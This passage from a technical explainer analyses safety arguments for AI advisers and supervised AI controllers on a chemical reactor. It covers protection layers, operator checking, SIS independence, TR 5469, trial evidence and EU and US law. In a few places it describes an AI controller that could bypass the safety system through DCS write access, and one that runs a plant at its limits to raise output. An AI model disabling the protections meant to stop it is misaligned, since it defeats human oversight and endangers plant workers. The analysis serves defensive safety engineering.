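This premise is the easiest to verify. Engineers can connect the AI through a link that carries data only out of the control system. Neither a software fault nor an intruder who takes over the AI's computer can then change the reactor's setpoint. The protection is weaker if operators can apply a recommendation with one click, because the click needs a route into the control system that a fault or an intruder could also use.

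But the premise covers only the AI's access to the valve, and the AI can also influence the operator. An operator who follows a wrong recommendation sets the valve as the AI would have set it.

### A competent operator checks each recommendation

According to Bridges and Clark (2011) in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, if one member of a work group made the mistake that started an upset, analysts assume that nobody in the group can serve as a protection layer against it. This includes supervisors, because colleagues quickly come to trust each other. A separate group counts only if it shares no staff with the first, has an incentive to find mistakes, and can show through audits that it measures things independently.

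An operator checking an AI could easily fall short of that standard. The operator may come to trust the AI as much as they would a colleague and, like participants in the spacecraft-cabin experiments, check it too little. The trend on the screen may also come from the same sensor the AI used.

### The protection layers stay as they were

Installing an AI adviser doesn't change the SIS or the relief valve. But the operator's response is also a protection layer, and the advice is meant to change it. The operator's PFD of 0.1 is based on an operator who diagnoses faults without an AI, so engineers can't assume that it still applies.

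Managers may also change the layers later because the AI seems to work well. They might hold fewer drills, remove an alarm that the AI usually predicts, or give each operator more units to watch. Bridges and Clark advise assuming that operators will always fail at a response they don't practise often enough, so cutting the drills could remove the whole layer.

### Five ways advice can fail

Suppose the example reactor's cooling pump trips, and the operator should start the standby pump, or cut the feed if the pump won't start.

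| Failure | Example | Effect on the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The AI loses its data connection during the upset | The operator has only the alarm, and may be out of practice at diagnosis |
| Late | The advice arrives when the operator is halfway through another response | The operator loses time deciding whether to switch |
| Wrong | The AI blames the temperature sensor and recommends waiting | The reactor keeps heating up |
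| Right but misread | The AI recommends cutting the feed to 20%, and the operator cuts it by 20% | Most of the feed continues, and so does most of the heat |
| Right but distracting | The AI suggests a way to save steam on a nearby column | The operator notices the reactor alarm late |

In all five cases the SIS should still stop the reaction, so the usual result is lost production and a demand on the SIS.

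Wrong advice is probably a bigger danger than misread advice. According to an article on alarm response from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), most failed responses go wrong while the operator is detecting or diagnosing the problem. Operators who know what to do seldom turn the wrong valve. Advice can therefore do the most good or the most damage during diagnosis, depending on whether it is right.

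The article also describes attention tunnelling, in which operators concentrate so hard on one area that they ignore alarms from another. It warns that telling trained operators the obvious only adds noise. An adviser that comments on everything could therefore do harm even if every comment were correct.

The operator has to be able to see when the AI's advice is unavailable. If the screen is blank both when the AI finds nothing wrong and when it has stopped working, the operator may mistake a broken connection for a sign that nothing is wrong.

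### What credit an operator's response can claim

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems (SIS) in the process industries. HSE's guidance on its British edition divides alarms according to how much the alarm and the operator's response together reduce risk. If the plant claims a reduction of up to a factor of ten, the alarm needs careful management but doesn't count as part of a SIS. If the plant claims more, the alarm and the response count as a SIS and must meet the standard, which allows a SIS to include an operator.

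A plant that used its AI to justify claiming a PFD below 0.1 would therefore face much stricter requirements. HSE says that any supporting software would need the same level of integrity as the rest of the function. It also cites EEMUA's guidance that the written response to a safety-related alarm should be "simple, obvious and invariant". An AI that composes a new recommendation for each upset would have difficulty meeting the requirement to be invariant.

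Companies differ widely in the credit they allow. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some give none and others claim a risk reduction of up to 100 times. Bridges and Clark describe a PFD of 0.1 as the norm if the operator has at least 20 minutes and can finish responding in the time available. Some organisations accept 10 or even 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room. Under ideal conditions, Bridges and Clark expect a PFD of about 0.05, which analysts normally round up to 0.1.

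Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, adds that the response should usually be allowed no more than half the process safety time. In the fast cooling failure used for the takeover time budget, the reactor becomes dangerous after 12 minutes, so the limit would be six minutes. The full response takes nine minutes and would earn no credit, but the drilled response of stopping the feed takes five and could qualify. The PFD of 0.1 in the example therefore assumes either a slower upset or a drilled response.

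### Why advice is not a separate layer

It is tempting to count the operator's alarm response as one layer and the AI's advice as another, each with a PFD of 0.1. The example reactor would then appear ten times safer:

claimed accident frequency = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year

Bridges reports the CCPS rule that no single failure may disable two layers. With minor exceptions, layers can't share any components, including the small valves and tubing that connect a sensor to the process. If the AI and the alarm use the same temperature sensor and its reading sticks at 80 °C, the alarm won't sound and the AI won't detect a problem. If they share a network, a network failure could also cut off both.

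Even with separate sensors and networks, the advice and the alarm depend on the same operator, and both fail if that person is busy elsewhere.

Similar arguments arise over conventional equipment. *Role of Alarm System in Safety Instrumented Systems* quotes an example from the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 in which an alarm counts as a protection layer because it is in a different controller from the temperature loop. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2016) describes a team that claimed a tenfold risk reduction for a control system's routine control and another for its alarms, and questions whether this is good practice. Taking credit for an AI that relied on the same control system would add a third claim for that system.

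Analysts should therefore treat the advice as part of the operator's layer, which the advice may make better or worse. The AI would count as a separate layer only if it had its own sensor and network and alerted a different person who could stop the reaction independently.

### How much wrong advice is too much

Suppose the operator fails in 10% of demands without advice, 4% with right advice and 60% with wrong advice. If w is the share of demands in which the advice is wrong, then:

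PFD = 0.04 × (1 − w) + 0.60 × w

If 5% of the advice is wrong, the PFD is 0.038 + 0.030, or 0.068. The accident frequency falls from 0.0001 to 0.000068 a year, or about one accident in 15,000 years. This is still nearly seven times the frequency claimed when the advice is counted as a separate layer. The 5% of demands with wrong advice account for 44% of the operator's failures.

The benefit disappears when the PFD is back at 0.10:

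break-even w = (0.10 − 0.04) / (0.60 − 0.04) = 0.107, or about 11%

The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change in assumptions | Break-even share of wrong advice |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Operators fail in 30% of demands with wrong advice | 23% |
| Operators fail in 90% of demands with wrong advice | 7% |
| Operators fail in only 5% of demands without advice | 2% |

Better checking roughly doubles the amount of wrong advice the plant can tolerate. The last row shows that a plant with very good operators would gain little from an adviser and could easily end up worse off.

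The share of wrong advice, w, must be measured only during demands, because an AI can be accurate overall and still perform poorly in upsets. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations across a site, ten of them during demands. If it gets two of those ten wrong and everything else right, it is 99.8% accurate overall, but w is 20% and the PFD is 0.152, which is worse than having no AI. This is plausible because upsets are the conditions an AI has encountered least often.

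Missing advice also affects the probability of failure on demand (PFD). If the advice is right in 75% of demands, wrong in 5% and absent in 20%, the PFD is 0.08. But if operators have come to depend on the AI and now fail in 20% of the demands where advice is absent, the PFD rises to 0.10 and the AI no longer provides a benefit.

### Where real values could come from

These failure rates are illustrative, and even the ordinary 10% needs evidence. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether plants do enough to make sure operators succeed 90% of the time.

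Bridges and Clark describe an inexpensive way to test how reliably operators respond to alarms. At three chemical plants in the United States, Canada and Malaysia, staff handed operators a card describing an alarm and timed the response. The operators passed all 98 tests, taking 2 to 7 minutes on average when they had 10 to 30. With no failures in 98 tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Bridges and Clark suggest doubling the observed error rate to allow for the stress of a real event, which would raise that figure to about 6%. The tests also didn't measure whether operators would notice the alarm, because the card told them about it.

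A plant could repeat these drills on a simulator with right advice, wrong advice and no advice. It would need about 280 runs with right advice and 280 with none to tell a failure rate of 4% from one of 10%. With about 90 runs with wrong advice, it could estimate the failure rate for wrong advice to within 10 percentage points. Wrong advice should be rare in the drills, since operators who expect it will check more carefully than usual. Each operator could therefore supply only a few of the runs with wrong advice, and several plants would probably have to pool their results.

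The share of wrong advice is harder to measure, because real demands are rare. Engineers would need to see the AI give correct advice on 27 demands in a row to show with 95% confidence that the share is below the break-even point. The example reactor loses its cooling once in ten years, so this would take 270 years on one reactor, or just under three years on 100 similar ones. Engineers would therefore have to rely largely on simulated upsets and recordings of past ones.

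### Wen's estimates of the combined risk

He Wen of the University of Alberta has tried to calculate the risk when people and automated systems work together. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* examines a vessel that separates gas from liquid and could burst if the pressure rises too far. The AI in this calculation is conventional control, alarm and shutdown equipment, so the results don't measure the effect of AI advice. They do show how much such risk estimates depend on the method used to calculate them.

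| Method | Probability of an accident |
|---|---|
| Equipment alone | 0.000815 |
| LOPA, with people | 0.0000001 |
| Bayesian network with people, best case | 0.0000076 |
| Bayesian network with people, worst case | 0.00011 |

Wen concludes that people do a lot to compensate for equipment failures. The LOPA result is the product of four PFDs: 0.01 for routine control, 0.1 for the operator's alarm response, 0.01 for the SIS and 0.01 for a manual shutdown. Multiplying them treats the alarm response and the manual shutdown as independent, although the same operator might be responsible for both. The manual shutdown figure is also for a trained person under no stress, but this person would be acting after everything else had failed.

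The Bayesian network includes causes of human error such as fatigue and time pressure. Its results are 76 to 1,100 times as high as the LOPA result, partly because the two methods use different input data, some of which is expert judgement. The figure for equipment alone comes from another author's data, so the table can't show exactly how much human error contributes.

Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, takes a different approach and measures conflict between the AI and the operator. They may differ in what they observe, how they interpret it or what they do. For observations, Wen takes the distance d between the two readings and calculates:

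severity = e^d − 1

risk = probability of conflict × severity

If the AI's sensor on the example reactor reads 84 °C and the operator's separate gauge reads 80 °C, the distance is 4 and the severity is about 54. If the operator has no separate gauge and relies on the AI's sensor, the distance is zero and so is the calculated risk. The measure is therefore higher when the operator has evidence that could expose a mistake than when the operator and the AI rely on the same faulty sensor. It also depends on the units. In Fahrenheit the same gap is 7.2 degrees and the severity is about 1,340, so engineers would have to put the readings on a common scale first.

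A growing gap could still be a useful signal that someone should investigate. Wen suggests that a person outside the human-AI team might settle such conflicts promptly. On the example reactor, that person would have to answer within minutes. *A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems* (Wen and Khan, 2024) proposes a mathematical model for choosing how to resolve these conflicts.

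### Cautions from process-safety writers

Companies hope that AI can replace the knowledge they lose when senior staff retire and younger staff change jobs. Frank (2024), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) and process safety*, asked AI for help with process-safety questions and found errors and gaps in the answers. Frank concluded that AI was not yet ready to replace this knowledge and advised caution, especially for less experienced staff.

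AI models have improved greatly since then, so the specific errors may be out of date, but the caution about inexperienced staff still holds. The safety argument depends on a competent operator checking each recommendation, which is less likely in a plant that uses AI to make up for lost experience.

The Process Safety Report's *Artificial Intelligence in Process Safety* (2026) is more positive about AI's potential but argues that data alone can't make a plant safe, because safety also depends on conservative design, human judgement and an organisation's memory of its past. Writers on alarms have long been similarly cautious about relying on operators. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* says that an operator's response should never be the last line of defence. That rule should still apply when an AI adviser is added.

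### When there is no time to check

A serious objection to the whole argument is that operators under time pressure don't really check the advice. In the fast cooling failure, an operator could meet the six-minute limit only by relying entirely on the advice instead of spending three minutes on a diagnosis, which would leave no time to question it. Bridges says that operators often have no time even to consult a procedure once an alarm sounds. Bridges and Clark estimate that a badly managed workload can multiply error rates by up to 10, and that fatigue can multiply them by up to 20.

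If operators followed every recommendation unchecked and wrong advice always led to failure, the PFD with 5% wrong advice would be 0.088. This is slightly better than the 0.10 for unaided operators, but the break-even point would drop to about 6% wrong advice. Safety would then depend on the AI's accuracy, and the plant would have to justify that accuracy much as it would for an AI that acts by itself.

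The best reply is to do most of the checking before the upset. Engineers can approve a small set of responses in advance, as TotalEnergies' experts did with the alarm guidance at Port Arthur. They can choose responses that are safe even if the diagnosis is wrong, such as stopping the feed, and drill operators in them. In a fast upset the AI would only recommend one of these responses, and it would suggest a new one only when there was time to check it. This works well for known faults, but the list may have no suitable response to an unfamiliar one, and the plant would then have to rely on the operator's judgement and the SIS.

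The objection also has much less force for advice about running a stable process efficiently, such as Evonik's, where operators can take their time.

To test the reply, researchers would give experienced operators the same wrong recommendation with 5, 10 or 20 minutes to act, on a quiet shift and during an alarm flood. They would record how often operators looked at a separate gauge before acting, and how often operators failed compared with those who had no advice. The formaldehyde-plant trials did not test this. If operators failed in 90% of the five-minute runs but 30% of the 20-minute runs, the plant could tolerate 7% wrong advice in fast upsets and 23% in slow ones. An AI that was wrong in 10% of demands would then be worth having only in slow upsets, so the plant should hide its recommendations in fast ones.

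## The safety argument for supervised AI control

An AI that controls the reactor can make a dangerous move before anyone has looked at it, so the safety argument can't depend on an operator checking each action first. It has three other premises:

- The AI stays within limits that engineers have set.
- An independent, conventional SIS stops the process if the AI gets something wrong.
- The operator can take over.

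"Conventional" here means fixed logic that engineers can read and test, with no learned model in it. The second premise matters most, because the SIS provides a hundredfold risk reduction and the operator only a tenfold one. If the limits are too loose and the operator takes over too late, the SIS is the last automatic protection in the calculation.

### The AI as a cause of demands

So far, the demands on the example reactor's safety system have come from cooling failures, which happen 0.1 times a year. An AI controller can also create demands, for instance by raising the setpoint to 82 °C when the cooling valve is already almost fully open. HSE says that if a control system's failures can raise the demand rate on a safety system, designers should account for the rate and type of those failures and keep the two systems separate.

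HSE also limits the reliability a plant can claim for an ordinary control system to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, which is about 0.09 a year, or one every 11 years. If a plant claims a lower rate to show that its risk is tolerable, it has to design and test the controller as a safety-related system. Few plants could do that with a learned controller, so analysts should add at least 0.09 demands a year for the AI, nearly doubling the reactor's total, unless they can show that some of the AI's failures are harmless.

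The AI may also prevent some demands. A controller that lowers the setpoint early on a hot afternoon avoids an upset that would otherwise have reached the operator. Analysts need to estimate both how many demands the AI prevents and how many it causes. Plant staff will notice the prevented upsets more easily than the rare ones the AI might cause.

### How much credit the control system can earn

IEC 61511 allows a plant to count a function of its control system as a protection layer, but only for a risk reduction of up to a factor of ten. According to *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* (Derbyshire, 2016), the second edition added a limit of one such layer if the control system caused the upset and two if something else did.

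Suppose the AI starts an upset by raising the reactor's setpoint. Because the DCS both enforces the AI's limits and sounds the high-temperature alarm, the plant can take credit for the limits or the operator's response to the alarm, but not both. The plant in the example already takes credit for the operator's response, so it can't count the limits in the calculation, however useful they are in practice.

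Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and sits on the American committee that works on the standard, explains that two functions can together reduce risk by a factor of 100 if they share only the control system's central processor. They need separate sensors, input cards, output cards and valves. Adding a third function can't raise the risk reduction to a factor of 1,000, because the shared processor fails too often.

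Marszal also warns against counting a DCS's backup controller as a second layer. The backup takes over only if the system detects that the main controller has failed. Even if a backup copy of an AI model took over, it would make the same mistake as the original when given the same readings.

### What separation requires

IEC 61511 assumes that the control system does not meet the standard's safety requirements. The SIS must therefore be separate and independent from it, but only "to the extent that" the SIS's safety integrity is not compromised. In another episode of the Kenexis podcast, Marszal calls this wording backpedalling. The two systems may exchange operating data, and they may share devices if the plant can show that a control failure would not disable a safety function.

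The alternative is to build the control system to the same rules as the SIS. Marszal says this generally makes a plant impossible to run, because every setpoint change would need formal approval. An AI that moves setpoints every few minutes could hardly work under that rule.

Emerson, an automation company, recounts Marszal's example of a refinery heater with one flow sensor for both control and shutdown. The sensor's insulation fell off in cold weather, and its reading stopped changing. An operator later lowered the flow setpoint. Because the stuck reading was above the new setpoint, the controller kept closing the valve until the flow stopped. The safety instrumented system (SIS) used the same reading, so it did not shut off the heat, and the heater exploded.

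On the example reactor, the equivalent would be a shared temperature sensor stuck at 79 °C. The controller would keep closing the cooling valve to bring the reactor up to 80 °C, and neither the alarm nor the SIS would respond. If the sensor stuck like this once in 100 years, it would cause 0.01 accidents a year, a hundred times the baseline for the whole reactor. The fault could also take effect sooner under an AI, because an AI changes setpoints more often than an operator does.

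Kenexis' *Sharing BPCS SIS field equipment* says a plant can keep a shared sensor only if it proves that the dangerous failure rates of the sensor and of the whole loop around it are both lower than the tolerable frequency of the accident. For the reactor, that could mean less than one dangerous failure in 10,000 years. Kenexis finds that separate hardware usually costs less than the analysis needed to prove this. Where sharing is unavoidable, Emerson's account suggests at least three sensors, so that the SIS can act on the readings of any two.

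Some plants fit the SIS's shut-off device to an ordinary control valve, so control and shut-off depend on the same valve. If the AI uses that valve to set the reactor's feed rate and the valve sticks open, the excess feed starts an upset and the SIS can't shut off the feed.

**Shared networks and tools.** The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) describes designs ranging from a control system and SIS that share nothing to both running in the same controller. In between, the two may be linked by a simple data connection, or may share a network and perhaps an engineer's workstation. The association says that cyber risk rises with integration, and that control systems change far more often than safety systems. An AI that engineers retrain every few months would widen that difference. If they use the same workstation for both systems, each update is another chance to alter the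 SIS by mistake.

Marszal notes that the control system routinely sends bypass and reset commands to the SIS over the data link between them. A bypass disables a safety function during testing or repair, so an AI with permission to write to any point in the DCS might be able to switch off the protection meant to stop it. Engineers can prevent this by letting the AI write only to named setpoints and by using a physical switch for bypasses. The second edition of the standard also requires a security risk assessment, which should treat the AI's computer as a possible entry point for attackers.

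### How TR 5469 classifies AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is the main international guidance on AI in safety systems, and the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted it unchanged. It covers three uses: AI inside a safety function, AI that helps engineers develop a safety function, and AI-controlled equipment guarded by a safety function that contains no AI. The third is the arrangement proposed for the reactor.

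It also sorts AI into usage levels according to how it can affect safety. The reactor examples below are illustrations.

| Level | Role of the AI | On the example reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within the safety system | A neural network decides when to stop the reaction |
| A2 | Works within the safety system but can't make its decisions | An AI checks the SIS's sensors for faults |
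| B1, B2 | Used only while developing the safety system | An AI helps engineers write the shutdown logic |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An AI controls the temperature |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | An AI on a separate network forecasts sales |

An AI controller belongs at level C in TR 5469, which gives the example of an AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system.

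AI is also classified by technology, and the level determines how much the class matters. Engineers can develop Class I AI under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for Class III when the report came out. Existing standards are enough for any class at level D, but a Class III controller at level C has no recognised route to acceptance. A company whose controller uses a large neural network therefore has an incentive to call it level D. A separate SIS is not enough to justify that, because the controller still affects how often the SIS has to act.

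The guarding function stays conventional for a similar reason. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, does not recommend AI at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 or above. The concerns include whether engineers can predict, understand and test what the software does. SILs run from 1 to 4, with higher levels for more reliable functions. The example SIS, with a PFD of 0.01, is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

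On the first premise, TR 5469 cautions that simple limits on an AI's output may be so restrictive that the AI just behaves like the limiter. Such limits also suit a reactor poorly because its temperature takes time to respond. A more advanced approach uses barrier functions, which define a region of plant conditions that the process can't leave if the controller meets their constraints. For the reactor, the highest permitted temperature would fall as the cooling valve opened. When the reactor nears the edge of the region, a conventional controller takes over. The guarantee that the process stays inside the region depends on an accurate process model, as did the filter tested on a simulated column.

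TR 5469 is also cautious about the third premise, noting that a human supervisor sometimes doesn't reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, a driver who hasn't noticed black ice takes over from an automated car because it seems to be driving too carefully. A reactor operator could make the same mistake by restoring the setpoint to 80 °C without realising that the cooling water was warming.

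TR 5469 describes methods but doesn't set requirements. A planned series of technical specifications, TS 22440, is meant to set them but is still in draft. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* says that a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing it. Part 1 contains the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024, and the German standards body DIN still lists it as a project in its *Artificial intelligence* entry. The scope of Part 1 includes conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. Until the series is final, a plant can use the drafts for ideas but can't claim to meet the specification.

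### What trial hours prove

A plant might hope to justify a low failure rate for the AI by running it for a while without trouble. If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in time T is:

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in a trial of length T is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. After a trial with no dangerous failures, engineers can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/T.

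| Time without a dangerous failure | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 35 days | 31 a year |
| 1 year | 3 a year |
| 4 years | 0.75 a year |
| 30 years | 0.1 a year |

The first row matches the initial trial at the ENEOS distillation column. Thirty-five days without a dangerous failure can't, by themselves, rule out a rate as high as 31 failures a year, though that would be a very pessimistic guess at the controller's actual rate. Even the four years of routine use that ENEOS reports leave a bound more than seven times the reactor's 0.1 cooling failures a year. If one dangerous failure occurred during the trial, the bound would rise to about 4.7/T, and showing a rate of 0.1 a year or less would take 47 years.

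Thirty similar reactors could together supply 30 years of operating experience in one year if they ran the same version of the controller under similar conditions. Even then, a fault common to all of them might not appear until their first heatwave. Retraining the controller can also mean counting the years of experience again from zero.

A simulator can produce 30 years of operation much faster than a real plant can, but the result applies to the simulated plant, which may differ from the real one. TR 5469 likewise says that test statistics hold only if the test data are sufficiently similar to the data in real use. It suggests including rare but serious events more often than they really occur. For the reactor, engineers could simulate thousands of pump failures in warm weather, which would be much more informative than thousands of hours of uneventful operation.

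Plant staff can also learn from less serious events. If the AI is supposed to keep the cooling valve below 85% open, each failure to do so is a warning, and there may be dozens a year. A falling count would be encouraging, but a separate argument is needed to show that fewer near misses mean fewer dangerous failures.

### The reactor with an AI in control

Suppose the AI causes 0.1 demands a year, close to the lowest rate that HSE lets an ordinary control system claim. Together with the cooling failures, that makes 0.2 demands a year. The operator still fails to handle 10% of the cooling failures but fails in 50% of the upsets the AI causes, which are less familiar and harder to notice. Across both kinds, takeover fails in 30% of cases:

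accident frequency = 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0006 a year

This accident rate is six times the baseline, about one accident in 1,700 years instead of one in 10,000, because demands have doubled and the takeover failure rate has tripled. The SIS now has to act 0.06 times a year, or about once in 17 years instead of once in 100.

Now suppose the AI is much better. It prevents most upsets and causes few, so demands fall by half to 0.05 a year. But because operators rarely have to step in, they are out of practice and takeover fails in 20% of cases:

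accident frequency = 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

The accident frequency would be the same as without the AI. The plant would look safer because staff would see half as many upsets, but each upset would be twice as likely to get past the operator.

For a given SIS, the condition for breaking even is simple:

demands per year × share of takeovers that fail = 0.01

| Demands a year | Takeover failures the plant can tolerate |
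|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 20% |
| 0.02 | 50% |

An AI that cut demands to 0.02 a year would leave the reactor safer even if operators failed in 40% of takeovers. However, showing that the AI itself causes fewer than 0.02 demands a year would take 150 reactor-years without a demand caused by the AI. The takeover failure rate is easier to measure, because operators can practise on a simulator.

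The plant could instead compensate with a better SIS. In the first case, a PFD of 0.0017 would bring the accident frequency back to about 0.0001 a year. That puts the SIS well into SIL 2, which requires stricter design and more testing. It also makes the AI's failures critical to whether the risk is acceptable, whereas TR 5469 describes level C as covering AI whose failures are not critical in this way.

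### Sutton's objection

Ian Sutton, a writer on process safety, argues that an AI can stay within every limit and still make a plant less safe. In *Process Safety, Gorillas and AI*, he imagines an AI that maximises the throughput of a crude-oil unit and is correctly forbidden to exceed the equipment's limits. The AI learns that running very close to those limits raises production by 1% to 2%, so it keeps the unit there. A drifting instrument or a sticky valve can then push the unit out of control.

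The example reactor shows how much margin can be worth. Suppose that after a total loss of cooling, the reactor takes 10 minutes to heat from 80 °C to the 90 °C trip limit, and that it heats in proportion to the reaction rate, which doubles every 10 °C. The time available from a starting temperature T is then:

minutes to trip = 20 × (2^(−(T − 80)/10) − 0.5)

| Starting temperature | Production | Time until the SIS trips |
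|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 100 | 10 minutes |
| 82 °C | 115 | 7.4 minutes |
| 85 °C | 141 | 4.1 minutes |
| 89 °C | 187 | 0.7 minutes |

Stopping the feed, the response operators practise, takes five minutes. If the alarm sounds promptly, this can prevent a trip when the temperature starts at 80 °C or 82 °C, but not at 85 °C. In this simple model the SIS still trips at the same temperature, but the AI has left the operator too little time to act first. More demands then reach the SIS, and the takeover failure rate used in the calculation is no longer valid.

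One reply is that none of this is new, and Sutton accepts that many existing advanced control systems already tend to run near their limits. Plants have experience managing this tendency, but that experience also shows that it needs managing. A learned controller may also find profitable operating points that its designers didn't consider.

A better reply is that steadier control needs less margin. If the temperature swings by 3 °C around a setpoint of 82 °C, it peaks at 85 °C. An AI that keeps the swings to 1 °C could hold 84 °C with the same peak. This argument is fair for ordinary variation, but it doesn't cover a cooling failure, which leaves about 5.2 minutes from 84 °C and 7.4 minutes from 82 °C, however steady the temperature was beforehand.

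Engineers can also build the margin into the limits. HSE says a safety system's performance depends partly on adequate margins between normal and safe operation. For the reactor, engineers could require at least seven minutes between a total loss of cooling and a trip, which would cap the temperature at about 82 °C. This would answer most of the objection, because an AI running at the edge of its limits would still leave the operator time to respond. But the plant has to keep that cap even after several years without an incident, when managers can see exactly how much production they lose to it.

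### What each argument rests on

The two safety arguments use the same SIS but need different evidence about the AI and the operator.

| | AI advice | Supervised AI control |
|---|---|---|
| First defence against a wrong output | The operator checks it before acting | Limits restrict it, and the operator corrects it afterwards |
| How the AI can cause a demand | An operator follows wrong advice | The AI acts wrongly by itself |
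| What the plant must measure | How often advice is wrong in upsets, and how often operators follow it | How often the AI causes demands, and how often takeovers fail |
| What most weakens the argument | Operators have no time to check | The SIS shares equipment with the control system |
| Accidents a year if the operator's layer always fails | 0.001, with 0.1 demands a year | 0.002, if the AI doubles the demands |

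The advisory argument is easier to make when the operator isn't part of the safety function. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) places its AI at level D. The AI helps operators understand where leaking hydrogen will spread, while a separate emergency shutdown system with conventional logic provides the protection. Level D is reasonable there if the shutdown acts the same way whatever the operators do. That level would be harder to justify on the example reactor, where the operator's response is a protection layer.

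A plant can establish much of the safety argument for supervised control by inspection. Engineers can trace the wiring to confirm that the SIS has its own sensors and valves, check which points the AI can write to, and test the shutdown. They can't determine the AI's failure rate this way, so a cautious analyst would use HSE's limit of 0.09 a year and require the SIS and the operator to cope with failures at that rate. The argument for AI advice depends more on how people behave under pressure, which engineers can't confirm by inspection.

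If operators approve advice without reading it, there may even be fewer safeguards against the AI's mistakes than under supervised control, because a plant that relies on operators to check each setpoint may have no programmed limits on the values they can enter.

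## What law and official guidance require

Process-safety law applies to any important change at a hazardous plant, including the introduction of an AI system. The EU's AI Act adds strict duties for some AI systems, but these duties may not apply to many of the systems used in chemical plants. Neither body of law distinguishes AI advice from supervised AI control as clearly as the voluntary guidance does.

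### Process-safety law and management of change

The main American rule is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) standard *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, available in the eCFR. It covers processes that involve listed chemicals above a threshold quantity, as well as certain flammable gases and liquids. Whether it applies to the example reactor depends on what the reactor contains, regardless of what controls it.

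Management of change is the most important part for AI. *Managing Process Changes* (Airhart, 2019) explains that companies need written procedures for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) rules also require such procedures. Under the OSHA rule, the company must consider how a change affects safety before making it, and must train the affected staff before start-up. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a worn pump for an identical one.

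An AI controller clearly changes the plant's technology. An AI adviser is easier to overlook because it doesn't operate any equipment, but it can change how operators respond to an alarm, so the sensible reading is that both need a review.

Retraining is a harder case because the computer, the screen and the limits stay the same. A new version of the model can therefore look like a replacement in kind, such as swapping a pump for an identical one. But the retrained model may behave differently, for example by holding the reactor at 82 °C where the old one held 80 °C. Engineers therefore need to treat retraining as a change, although a full hazard study every month would be unworkable.

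Medical regulation offers a possible compromise. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin describes plans in which a manufacturer specifies future changes to an AI model, their risks and how it will test them. For the example reactor, such a plan might allow retraining within the existing limits of 76 °C to 82 °C if the new version passes a fixed set of simulated upsets. Wider limits, new inputs or a move from advice to control would require a new hazard study.

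In the EU, the main law is the Seveso III Directive. Article 11 covers modifications to an installation, establishment or storage facility that could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards. Before making such a modification, the company must review its safety report and safety management system, update them where necessary and tell the authorities about the updates. These duties would probably apply to adding a controller that could double the demands on the SIS, but would rarely apply to adding a dashboard that saves steam.

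Seveso III, formally the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), uses "operator" to mean the person or company that runs the site, so these duties normally fall on the company rather than the person at the console.

### Which systems the AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act reserves its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describe two ways a system can fall into this category. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, if the product needs an independent conformity assessment. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III.

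Chemical production is not among those uses. The critical infrastructure entry in the text adopted by the European Union (2024) covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A chemical site that also heats a nearby town might qualify for that part of its work. But according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the Commission's draft also requires the company to be a designated "critical entity" under a separate directive.

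Annex I is the more likely route to high-risk status. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by datalawgy, lists pressure equipment among the products Annex I covers, and many reactor vessels are pressure equipment. An AI sold as part of a vessel's overpressure protection could therefore be high-risk. It is harder to argue that an AI is a component of the vessel if a plant adds it to its DCS to choose temperatures. So no matter how dangerous the reaction is, the example reactor's AI could fall outside the high-risk rules altogether.

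The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B. So most of the AI Act's high-risk provisions no longer apply directly to machinery, such as a compressor with built-in AI. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

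### The narrower safety-component test

The July amendment also changed what counts as a safety component. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, automation or user assistance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A controller whose failure would do so is therefore a safety component even if its supplier calls it an optimiser.

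A plant system that meets the test would probably be high-risk only if it also falls under Annex I or Annex III.

| System | Arrangement | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard that recommends ways to save steam | Advice | No, if bad advice can only waste steam or spoil product |
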